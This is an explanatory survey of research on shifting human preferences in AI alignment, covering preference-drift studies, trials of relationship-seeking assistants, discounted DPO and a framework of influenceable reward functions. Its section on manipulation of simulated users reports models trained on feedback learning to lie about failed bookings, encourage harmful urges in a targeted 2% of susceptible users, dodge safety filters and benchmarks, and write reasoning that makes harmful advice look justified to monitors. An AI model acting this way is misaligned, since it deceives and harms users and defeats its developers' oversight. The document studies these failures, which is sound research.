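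Noise explains at least part of this. If someone randomly departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, even a perfect model of her preferences will be wrong in 20% of cases. But predictions for the least stable people also got worse as more questions separated the training data from the test, which is a more specific sign of changing preferences. The decline was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training, but it was slow. In the group's regression for networks trained on the first session, these people's error rate rose by roughly one percentage point or less each time the number of intervening questions doubled.

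The study covered about a week of hypothetical decisions by people without medical training. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods.

### Moral change or noise

Keswani and colleagues think AI systems should follow legitimate changes in people's moral views, such as changes that come from experience and reflection, and ignore changes caused by fatigue or wandering attention. The two kinds are hard to tell apart in their own results. If the people who came to rely on fewer facts were saving effort, a system should follow their early answers. If they were instead working out their priorities by making choices, as the theory of preference construction suggests, the system should follow their late answers.

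Suppose a participant choosing who should receive a kidney first considers both years of life gained and dependent children, but by the last session considers only years of life. One patient would gain 15 years and has no children, and the other would gain 10 years and has three. The participant chooses the parent in the first session and the other patient in the last. Either fatigue or reflection could explain the change, but a hospital following her preferences should give the kidney to the parent if she was tired and to the other patient if she had reflected. This is a version of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because a change in the planner and a change in the reward can produce the same behaviour.

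A break could help distinguish the explanations in some cases, since a tired person should return to her earlier rule after resting. The participants had about two days between short sessions, so tiredness is a less likely explanation, but their boredom with the survey could have lasted through the breaks.

People whose answers stayed unstable pose a similar problem. They may not have formed a preference yet, so the system should keep asking. Or they may think such a serious decision requires reconsidering every fact, in which case the system could follow their current views and point out where they contradict themselves.

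Keswani and colleagues conclude that a learner needs people's reasons as well as their choices. Those reasons also need interpretation. Participants who finished all five sessions scored how much each fact influenced them. Scores from people with stable answers matched the fitted models least well, apparently because these people said more facts mattered to them than their choices reflected. The difference between groups was borderline significant.

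### A month of conversations with a warm AI

Using an AI assistant every day may change what people want. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two randomised trials with 3,534 people in the United Kingdom.

The group added a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers, to the internal activity of Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, as it wrote. They made five versions of the assistant by multiplying the vector by different amounts. At +1, the assistant joked, expressed simulated emotion, claimed to have its own experiences and seemed personally invested in the user. At −1, it was formal and impersonal. At 0, it was the ordinary model.

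In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics, with an assistant that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered further questions roughly a month later.

Kirk and colleagues wanted to separate *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but the coffee drinker wants coffee more and likes it less as her habit grows. The table compares all the relationship-seeking versions with all the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

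| Measure | Lead of relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Engaging, average over the month | +7.4 |
| Likeable, average over the month | +5.4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Relationship-seeking AI's lead in engagingness shrank as its ratings fell by 0.17 points per session and those of relationship-avoiding AI rose by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings did not change in this way, so people were not becoming more critical of relationship-seeking AI in general.

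By contrast, a measure of wanting increased. Sadness at the end of the week, which the group calls *separation distress*, rose by 1.9 points per week across all versions, and faster with relationship-seeking AI. Meanwhile, people increasingly felt that the AI didn't understand them. A single conversation with relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on the wish for AI companionship a month later, so the increase in the main trial seems to require repeated use.

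Better health doesn't explain the stronger wanting. After four weeks, the researchers found no difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection).

The evidence about wanting is less direct than the evidence about liking. The researchers paid people to take part, so how often they talked to the AI couldn't show how much they wanted to. The researchers measured separation distress with one question, and most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access for good. As a behavioural test, they let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions didn't differ significantly overall.

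Kirk and colleagues also classified individuals by how their ratings changed. For 45% of people, liking and wanting rose together, and for 23%, wanting rose while liking fell. They estimate that one more person showed this second pattern for every 23 people who used relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding AI. Ratings fluctuate from day to day, so some people probably fell into each category by chance, but chance alone shouldn't make a pattern more common with one version of the AI.

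The steering vector may have changed the assistant's sycophancy as well as its warmth. In tests without participants, sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% as the multiplier went from −1.5 to +1.5, a wider range than the trials used. People in the trials may therefore have been responding partly to the assistant agreeing with them.

### What a reward model learns from first impressions

Developers usually collect preferences from single, short interactions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from these interactions systematically overestimate long-run approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. If 10 points of engagingness equalled 1 unit of reward (an invented conversion, since the trial doesn't supply one), a reward model fitted to first-session ratings would score a relationship-seeking response 1.1 units higher than a relationship-avoiding one. The gap would be 0.74 units for a model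 fitted to ratings from the whole month, and 0.4 for one fitted to ratings from the twentieth session.

The next table shows how often a trained policy would produce the relationship-seeking response if the starting model produced it and the other response equally often. The last column subtracts 6 points for the harm a developer thinks the extra attachment does. This penalty is also invented and depends on a value judgement.

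| Ratings used | Learned gap | After training, eta = 1 | After training, eta = 0.25 | Same, with the 6-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 1.10 | 75% | 99% | 88% |
| Average over the month | 0.74 | 68% | 95% | 64% |
| Twentieth session | 0.40 | 60% | 83% | 31% |

Without the penalty, better data changes the result only in degree, because relationship-seeking AI was still ahead in the twentieth session and strong optimisation turns any lead into a large majority. If the trend had stayed linear, the lead would have disappeared at about session 32, in the seventh week, but nobody tested this and habituation often levels off. Relying on first impressions does the most damage when other considerations also matter. With the penalty, a developer who trusted first-session ratings would make the assistant much warmer, while one who used twentieth-session ratings would make it cooler.

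The penalty has to come from a source other than the ratings, because a rating of how engaging a conversation was doesn't measure sadness a month later. Measuring success by how often people come back would be worse, since return visits reflect wanting as well as liking. A system trained on return visits could score the coffee drinker's habit as growing satisfaction.

A reward model could also overestimate how much warmth people like. People in the trials liked the moderate version, with a multiplier of 0.5, more than any other, including the most intense one. A reward model trained only on comparisons between plain and moderately warm responses might learn that more warmth is always better. Current assistants are already on the warm side of the scale. A language model graded the responses of 100 systems, and the median AI model released in 2025 corresponded to a multiplier of about 0.28.

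### Giving recent labels more weight

If old labels no longer describe what people want, a learner can count them for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built this into direct preference optimisation (DPO). They begin with a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards depend on the date:

P(A over B at time t) = logistic(reward of A at t − reward of B at t)

The learner wants the rewards at the present time, T. It uses the ordinary DPO loss but multiplies the loss for each label by

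gamma^(T − t − 1)

so a label from the latest step has a weight of 1 and older ones count for less and less. This is exponential discounting applied to the past. With gamma at 0.95, a label loses about two-thirds of its weight in 20 steps.

For example, suppose annotators chose response A over B 75% of the time during the first 80 of 100 equal steps, but something changed in the last 20. The table shows the reward gap a learner would infer and the gap it should infer.

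| What happened in the last 20 steps | Annotators choose A | Correct gap | All labels equal | gamma = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They changed their minds after reflection | 25% | −1.10 | +0.62 | −0.29 |
| Strain biased them towards B | 25% | +1.10 | +0.62 | −0.29 |
| They were tired and chose at random | 50% | +1.10 | +0.85 | +0.36 |

Discounting old labels gives the right ranking in the first row but still understates the new preference. In the second row, it turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. The labels in these two rows are identical, so no value of gamma can rank both correctly. In the third row, the ranking stays correct but the gap shrinks, because discounting gives the most weight to the least informative labels.

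With a smaller gamma, the learner adapts faster but uses less of the data. With gamma at 0.8, the gap in the first row would be −1.07, close to the correct value. But the learner would average over the equivalent of only about 9 steps of equally weighted labels, compared with 39 when gamma is 0.95, so chance errors would affect its estimate more.

Son and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much reward the method loses, for a simple class of policies and assuming that total drift stays within some limit. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels. Standard methods need only 4 times as many when preferences don't change. The value of gamma in the proof depends on the limit on total drift, which a developer would have to know or guess.

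They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with simulated drift. In one dataset, survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method predicted the final opinions with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt so that DPO could learn the trend hardly helped. In other datasets, the labels switched from one reward model to another on a certain date. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, the new method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than DPO. When the preferences didn't change, it performed as well as DPO.

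These tests are favourable to the method because the newest labels were correct by design. None of the tests involved a person changing her mind, growing tired or forming a habit. In one set of tests, the group also calculated gamma from the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't normally know. The results support using the method where there is an independent reason to trust recent labels, for instance after new facts emerge or the law changes.

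### Tracking one person's changes

A developer can also track how each user's preferences change. The system in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps an explicit record of each user's preferences and revises it in response to feedback, for example when someone's favourite drink changes, so it avoids averaging old and new tastes. This works best for changes that the user notices and would endorse, but an automatic update could just as easily record a passing mood.

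Such systems always lag behind the user because they learn of a change only from feedback on something they have already done. *PREFER* (2026), on personalised summaries of reviews, simulated a user whose interest moved gradually from one aspect of a product to another. Both versions of the system responded late, but the one that selected its material partly at random recovered better. A system that shows people only what it predicts they like gets little evidence that they have started to like something else.

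Other methods suit changes that reverse. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) treat a decision-maker's priorities as hidden weights that shift with the circumstances, which fits someone who cares more about speed when she is late for work. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) aim for a policy that still performs acceptably if preferences differ from those in the training data. With this approach, developers don't have to predict the direction of the change, but they have to hedge against shifts that may never happen.

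Keswani and colleagues observe that giving recent choices more weight suits legitimate change and that methods designed for noisy labels suit random variation, but that neither identifies which of the two is present. A developer could collect some of the missing information with little effort by recording how long an annotator has been working, repeating a few questions after a rest and asking why an answer changed.

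None of these methods corrects for the first impressions in the trials by Kirk and colleagues. Discounting by date gives full weight to a label collected yesterday, even if the rater had never used the assistant before. Correcting for this would require a record of how many conversations each rater had already had. The learner could then give more weight to people with weeks of experience, but by that time the assistant has helped shape the preferences they use to judge it.

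## AI systems that change the preferences they are scored on

An assistant that changes what its users want also changes the scores they give it, so training can reward it for changing their preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to follow either her earlier instruction or her new one, much as a learner had to choose between the selves of the walker at the donut shop.

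In a second version of the story, the assistant changes the preferences it has to satisfy. During training, soothing Alice's worries about her health led to higher satisfaction than urging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. She stops worrying and is truly satisfied with her fast food, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

### A decision process with changing rewards

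Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next situation, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues define a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, which has a separate reward function for each *cognitive state* the person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything about her that affects how she judges the system's behaviour, such as her beliefs, moods and preferences. The transition rule also gives the probability of her next cognitive state, which the system's actions can affect.

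In this framework, one can judge any step from any cognitive state, including one the person isn't in at the time. For example, a sober person can have firm views about what a friend should let her do when she is drunk. She may therefore judge different policies to be best in different cognitive states. A policy that is best according to every reward function she could come to have is a natural choice. If there is no such policy, the process is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide which judgements count.

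Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if her reward functions develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy for it influences her. This definition applies even when the change in the person is a side effect and isn't what earns the reward. It also doesn't treat influence as bad in itself, since tutors and therapists are meant to change people.

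The comparison is hard to apply to some systems. A news feed has to show something, so it has no obvious way of doing nothing. In one example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction and admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is Bob, who has two possible cognitive states. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The table shows how Bob scores each action in each state. The scores for doing nothing come from an example in the paper's appendix that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.

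| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while Influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he stopped believing them. No policy is best for both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts for three steps. We could score each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment (real-time scoring), by those he started with, or by those he ends up with.

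| Plan | Real-time preferences | Initial preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing each time | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Show conspiracy theories each time | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −300 | +300 |

Under real-time scoring, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores 70 points more than doing nothing, or 100 more if doing nothing earned 0. His objection counts only at the first step, because after that he no longer objects. Final scoring ignores his objection. It would favour influencing him even if there were only one step, because the changed Bob gives the system 100 points for what it did, compared with 10 for doing nothing.

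Initial scoring gives the answer most people would want here, but only because Bob starts out in his natural state. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, the highest-scoring policy would keep him one, and would turn him back into one if he recovered by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every month wouldn't necessarily help, because he would give the same answers if he were still a conspiracy theorist.

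Initial scoring can also reward a system for changing someone's preferences, which is more surprising. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If the system makes him anxious about dehydration, he aims for three and drinks two. His score by his initial preferences rises from −1 to 0, because he now drinks the amount he originally wanted. But by his new preferences he scores his situation at −5, because he has missed his new target and worries about it.

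### Making people easier to please

A defender of real-time scoring could accept the result for Bob. Bob is unhappy for one step and happy for the rest, and perhaps an assistant should care how people feel at each moment. This defence requires comparing scores between selves, so that influenced Bob's +100 makes up for natural Bob's −100. Natural Bob might reply that he would have reported a much bigger penalty if he had known what scores his later self would give. His later self could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on escalating without limit.

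In another example from the appendix, the system's influence is harder to defend. Under a person's original preferences, doing nothing scores 5 points and influencing her scores 0. Under her influenced preferences, doing nothing scores 25 and influencing her scores 20. She would therefore rather the system did nothing, both before and after it influences her. Over three steps, doing nothing earns a real-time total of 15, while influencing her twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gets the higher score by turning her into someone who rates both actions more highly.

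Carroll and colleagues conclude that a system should respect a judgement on which all of a person's selves agree. Someone who cares only about happiness might disagree if the higher scores meant greater happiness. But the scores come from what people say or do when a system asks them to judge it, so higher scores may reflect lower standards instead of a better life.

### The same numbers with a different story

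The appendix has a mathematically identical example. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she doesn't want a nudge and scores it −100. Once she has exercised, she scores it +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired.

Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want the recommender to convert Bob. A rule based only on the rewards and transitions must treat the two cases the same, because both are identical in those respects. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem led to a similar conclusion about biases, that behaviour doesn't show which choices are mistakes. Here, even a learner given every reward function and how each one arises can't determine which should count.

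One objection is that the numbers leave out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are usually false and that exercise improves health. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument partly depends on an incomplete description, but reply that developers will seldom be able to collect every relevant fact, and that someone would still have to decide which facts make a change legitimate. A designer could write in the right answer for a single example, but this isn't practical for a system that could influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once.

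### Shorter and longer horizons

Researchers have disagreed about whether a system should plan a short or a long way ahead to avoid influence incentives. Carroll and colleagues explain why there are examples supporting both sides.

A short planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it makes some quicker influence less rewarding than doing nothing. In Bob's case, converting him yields a reward of 100 × (H − 2) over H steps and doing nothing yields 10 × H, so conversion yields more only if the system plans at least three steps ahead.

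But a short horizon also leaves out the delayed harms of influence. *Clickbait*, a headline that promises more than the article delivers, gets more clicks at first but later leaves readers disillusioned. A recommender that plans one step ahead promotes it, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

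Other kinds of influence increase the system's total reward when the horizon is long enough. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple, deterministic cases in which the system can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another. If the average real-time reward per step after the switch is higher than the best possible average without it, every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. An initial loss of reward only means that the horizon must be longer. For example, a switch that loses 1,000 points at first and then gains 1 extra point per step makes up the loss after 1,000 steps.

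Influencing someone can also give a higher total score at some horizons but not at shorter or longer ones. Suppose a system earns 1 point per step for leaving someone alone. If it influences her, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually going below zero. Influence gives the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A recommender may have hundreds of possible ways to influence people, each with its own range of horizons where it increases the total, so lengthening the horizon to remove the incentive for clickbait could create an incentive to encourage addiction.

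It can even be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a video service always recommends the video with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session. That watch time also depends on what the service recommends next. Each time the company deploys the system, collects new data and retrains the prediction, the system's current choice improves because it takes the later ones into account. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session, even though the system chooses only one video at a time. Real recommenders have noisier predictions and extra rules, so they may not reach that policy.

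### Eight objectives

Since changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that specify whose judgement counts. In the table, r(t, X) is the score under preferences X for what happens at step t. "Total" means the expected sum over all steps. The third column shows whether the best policy converts Bob when he starts in his natural state.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Converts Bob? | Main failure |
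|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | total of r(t, preferences at step t) | yes | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | total of r(t, preferences at the end) | yes | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | total of r(t, preferences at the start) | no | Locks in old preferences and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | total of r(t, preferences she would have at step t if the system did nothing) | no | Gives up on helping her improve on her natural course, and can still influence her |
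| Constrained real-time | the real-time total, using only policies that leave the course of her preferences unchanged | no | Often allows nothing but inaction |
| Myopic | r(t, preferences at step t), one step at a time | no | Allows quick influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged | total of r(t, preferences that the designer considers correct) | depends on the designer | Someone has to choose the correct preferences |
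| ParetoUD | no single total, but every reachable set of preferences must score the policy at least as high as inaction | no | Often allows nothing but inaction |

A system scored by a fixed set of preferences can still change the person's preferences. Charlie's preferences wouldn't change without the system, so the natural-shifts objective scores everything by his initial preferences, and making him anxious scores highest. The privileged objective has the same problem if the designer decides that Charlie's wish for two units is the correct one.

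Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious about overruling any of a person's selves. A policy must first be *unambiguously desirable*, which means that its total score over its whole course is at least as high as that of doing nothing, under every reward function the person could come to have. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, which means that no other passing policy scores higher under one of these reward functions and at least as high under all the others. Neither step requires comparing one self's scores with another's.

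This allows some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor would end up preferring whichever career the system encouraged, but all versions of Taylor think that remaining stuck is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career.

Only inaction passes for Bob, because each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, natural Bob's total falls by 110 compared with doing nothing. Similarly, the trainer can never nudge Diana, because tired Diana would object. An objective that protects every self also gives each one a veto, even a self that is tired or mistaken. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

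ParetoUD doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence either. In Charlie's case, the paper lists making him anxious as a best policy under this objective, and marks the result as hard to assess. The policy passes because Charlie would rather drink two units than one whether he aims for two, three or four. Each version of him compares the two outcomes with his own level of worry held fixed, so the worry doesn't affect the comparison. The objective takes into account whether each self likes the results, but not whether he likes having been changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest extending the framework so that people can also score the change from one set of preferences to another.

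### How closely training methods match

The eight objectives are idealised, and developers don't state any of them as their goal. Carroll and colleagues match them to existing methods by asking whose judgement each method uses. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are closest to the real-time objective, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A chatbot trained on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for every message in a long conversation would be similar. A system that learned a user's preferences once and then used them to plan long conversations would be closest to the initial objective.

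If a step is one token, ordinary RLHF resembles the final objective, because the annotator judges the response after reading all of it, when the text may already have changed her opinions. We would therefore expect it to produce sycophantic or deceptive answers. If a step is one turn of a conversation, RLHF resembles the myopic objective, because training usually considers only the score of the next response.

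The match is approximate in both cases. The token version assumes that annotators begin each response in the same state of mind. It also concerns influence on the annotator, who usually isn't the person the model will talk to later. A response that persuades the annotator may or may not persuade users. Real labels come from many people in many moods, so the learned objective is a mixture. Carroll and colleagues think this mixture is closer to the privileged objective, with the "correct" preferences chosen by accident. They expect it to create influence incentives too, but less predictable ones.

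### Manipulation of simulated users

An influence incentive means that the highest-scoring policies influence users' preferences, but training might not find those policies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used language models to simulate the users, so their results are evidence about training but not about how people behave.

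The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who approved or disapproved of its messages, and the researchers trained it on this feedback with a version of KTO. They used four settings.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
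| Booking | Seeming to complete a booking when the tool had failed | To lie that it had made the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks and steer users towards it |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

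Only the advice setting closely matches the theory, because there the model's words change what the user does, and the user's experience then changes later ratings. The other three settings mostly involve deceiving users or telling them what they already want to hear. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic because every simulated user who took the harmful step had a good experience.

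In the first experiments, all the users rewarded bad behaviour. The group then made only some users in the therapy setting susceptible. The background notes described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned this when the notes didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

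A made-up calculation shows why a small minority of susceptible users is enough to reward a model for treating them differently. Suppose ordinary users give good advice 1 point and encouragement 0, while susceptible users do the opposite. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that gives everyone good advice averages 0.98, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it prefers averages 1.00. The ordinary users' approval doesn't protect the susceptible users, because the model can keep that approval while encouraging only the susceptible users. The developer would see the average score rise by only 0.02.

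### Safeguards in the simulations

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. The first was to mix standard safety data into the training. It had little effect on the harmful therapy responses, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training examples.

The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. None of the several versions they tried was clearly best. Filtering often reduced the harm, but not always. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the obviously bad examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.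 This behaviour is harder for a filter or a user to recognise as manipulation.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which don't include the cues that trigger the behaviour, often missed the problem. Models trained on susceptible users frequently scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. Adding safety data improved the test scores without fixing the therapy responses, so a developer could have mistaken the model for a safer one. A developer would be more likely to find the behaviour by examining training conversations, especially those with the kinds of users who give unusual feedback.

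The group also had the trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when this required misreading the user's situation. Such text may not show how the model reaches its answers, so it is weak evidence that the model intends to manipulate users. But it suggests that a monitor reading the reasoning could find a harmful response well justified.

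These results depend on simulated people who reward harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that their conclusion requires only a small minority of such people. That is plausible for therapy, but the experiment doesn't estimate how large the minority is, how clearly real users reveal their weaknesses, or how often they would later withdraw their approval. Lengthening the training conversations to as many as ten steps didn't noticeably increase the harm, apparently because training became unstable. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the long-term influence that concerns Carroll and colleagues most.

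### Evidence from people

Studies with human participants support separate parts of the argument. Wen and colleagues showed that RLHF can teach a model to mislead human evaluators, but they measured evaluators' mistakes in judging correctness, not changes in what people wanted. Kirk and colleagues measured such changes in their trials of relationship-seeking AI, but they had made the AI warm on purpose, so the trials don't show that training on feedback would make an AI warm.

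The closest real-world case is OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which added users' ratings to the reward. The result resembles what happened with the simulated users, but other changes in the update may have contributed. OpenAI also did not report whether users' preferences shifted.

The evidence that recommenders have an incentive to change users' preferences is stronger than the evidence that they actually change them. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to study how recommenders trained for engagement could shift people's preferences. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues wrote that many questions remained about whether deployed recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. Clickbait is a documented problem, but it mostly exploits curiosity readers already have. A person's feed and interests can also change together without the feed causing the change, because a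 recommender follows her interests as well as shaping them.

A direct test would randomly assign people to use a system either as it was before training on user feedback or as it was after. Researchers would ask both groups what they wanted at the start, at the end and again after a break from the system. If preferences changed only among people using the trained version, and in a direction that raised its scores, this would be good evidence that training had taught the system to raise its scores by changing people's preferences. The researchers would still need a way to judge whether the change was good for those people.

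### Which self should count

Philosophers have argued for decades about how someone should choose when the choice will change what she values. Carroll and colleagues relate their objectives to this debate, starting with two theories that Derek Parfit discussed. On the *present-aim theory*, people should act on their present goals, without giving special weight to goals they will have later. On the *self-interest theory*, they should do what is best for them over their whole lives, even if it conflicts with their present goals.

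An example adapted from Parfit shows how serving someone's present aims can differ from serving their long-term interest. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, and he would hate it if he became one. An assistant that served his present aims would encourage him to write. Under the initial objective, it would keep encouraging him after he had come to hate poetry, and he would lose 10 points per step. An assistant that served his long-term interest might discourage him, but only if that interest consists of being happy, which Derek would deny.

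A third approach relies on people's later judgement. Laurie Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. This favours nudging Diana, but it also favours converting Bob, since he approves once he has changed. Richard Pettigrew objected that manipulation can produce the approval meant to justify it, and suggested requiring people to endorse a nudge both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends this test to longer plans and to every self the person could become. It excludes Bob's conversion, but it also excludes any valuable change that a person can't appreciate in advance, such as a child's reluctant first year of music lessons.

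Pettigrew's broader theory gives weights to a person's different selves and averages their values. If natural Bob and influenced Bob have equal weight, doing nothing scores (10 − 100) / 2 = −45 per step and showing conspiracy theories scores 0, so the system would convert him. Natural Bob needs about 65% of the weight to prevent this. If influenced Bob felt twice as strongly, natural Bob would need 78%. A designer can use the theory to compromise between selves instead of giving each a veto, but the result depends on the weights and on whether the selves' scores are comparable. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that we can separate a person's weights from her values, because natural Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he thinks of being a happy conspiracy theorist.

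Others appeal to an idealised self. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should aim for what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. This proposal explains why Bob's conversion seems wrong, assuming that a better-informed Bob would see through the conspiracy theories. It helps less with Derek, who may already know that poetry would make him unhappy and want to write anyway. It is also impractical as a source of training data, because nobody can ask an annotator's ideal self to compare two responses. A developer would have to guess the ideal preferences, and the guess would be another privileged objective.

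Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change over time and across contexts, so it is unclear what it would mean for a system to match them. They propose that AI systems should follow *normative standards* suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate them. An assistant would then aim to meet the standards for a good assistant instead of maximising any version of its user's satisfaction.

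Unlike the eight objectives, a role can distinguish between ways of changing someone. We expect a good teacher to change what students care about by giving reasons and examples, not by frightening them. By that standard, making Charlie anxious would be wrong even if he ended up drinking the right amount. A good personal trainer might nudge Diana if she had agreed to it when she signed up, and stop if she cancelled.

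People would still disagree about what the standards should be. When Alice takes back her instruction about fast food, some will think a good assistant should respect her change of mind, and others that it should hold her to her promise. To train a system to follow the standards, developers would still need annotators to judge its responses, and annotators can be misled too. AI systems could also change the standards over time. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their framework could describe this if a society's shared preferences took the place of one person's. But a standard negotiated by many people is harder for a system to shift than the preferences of the one user it is talking to.
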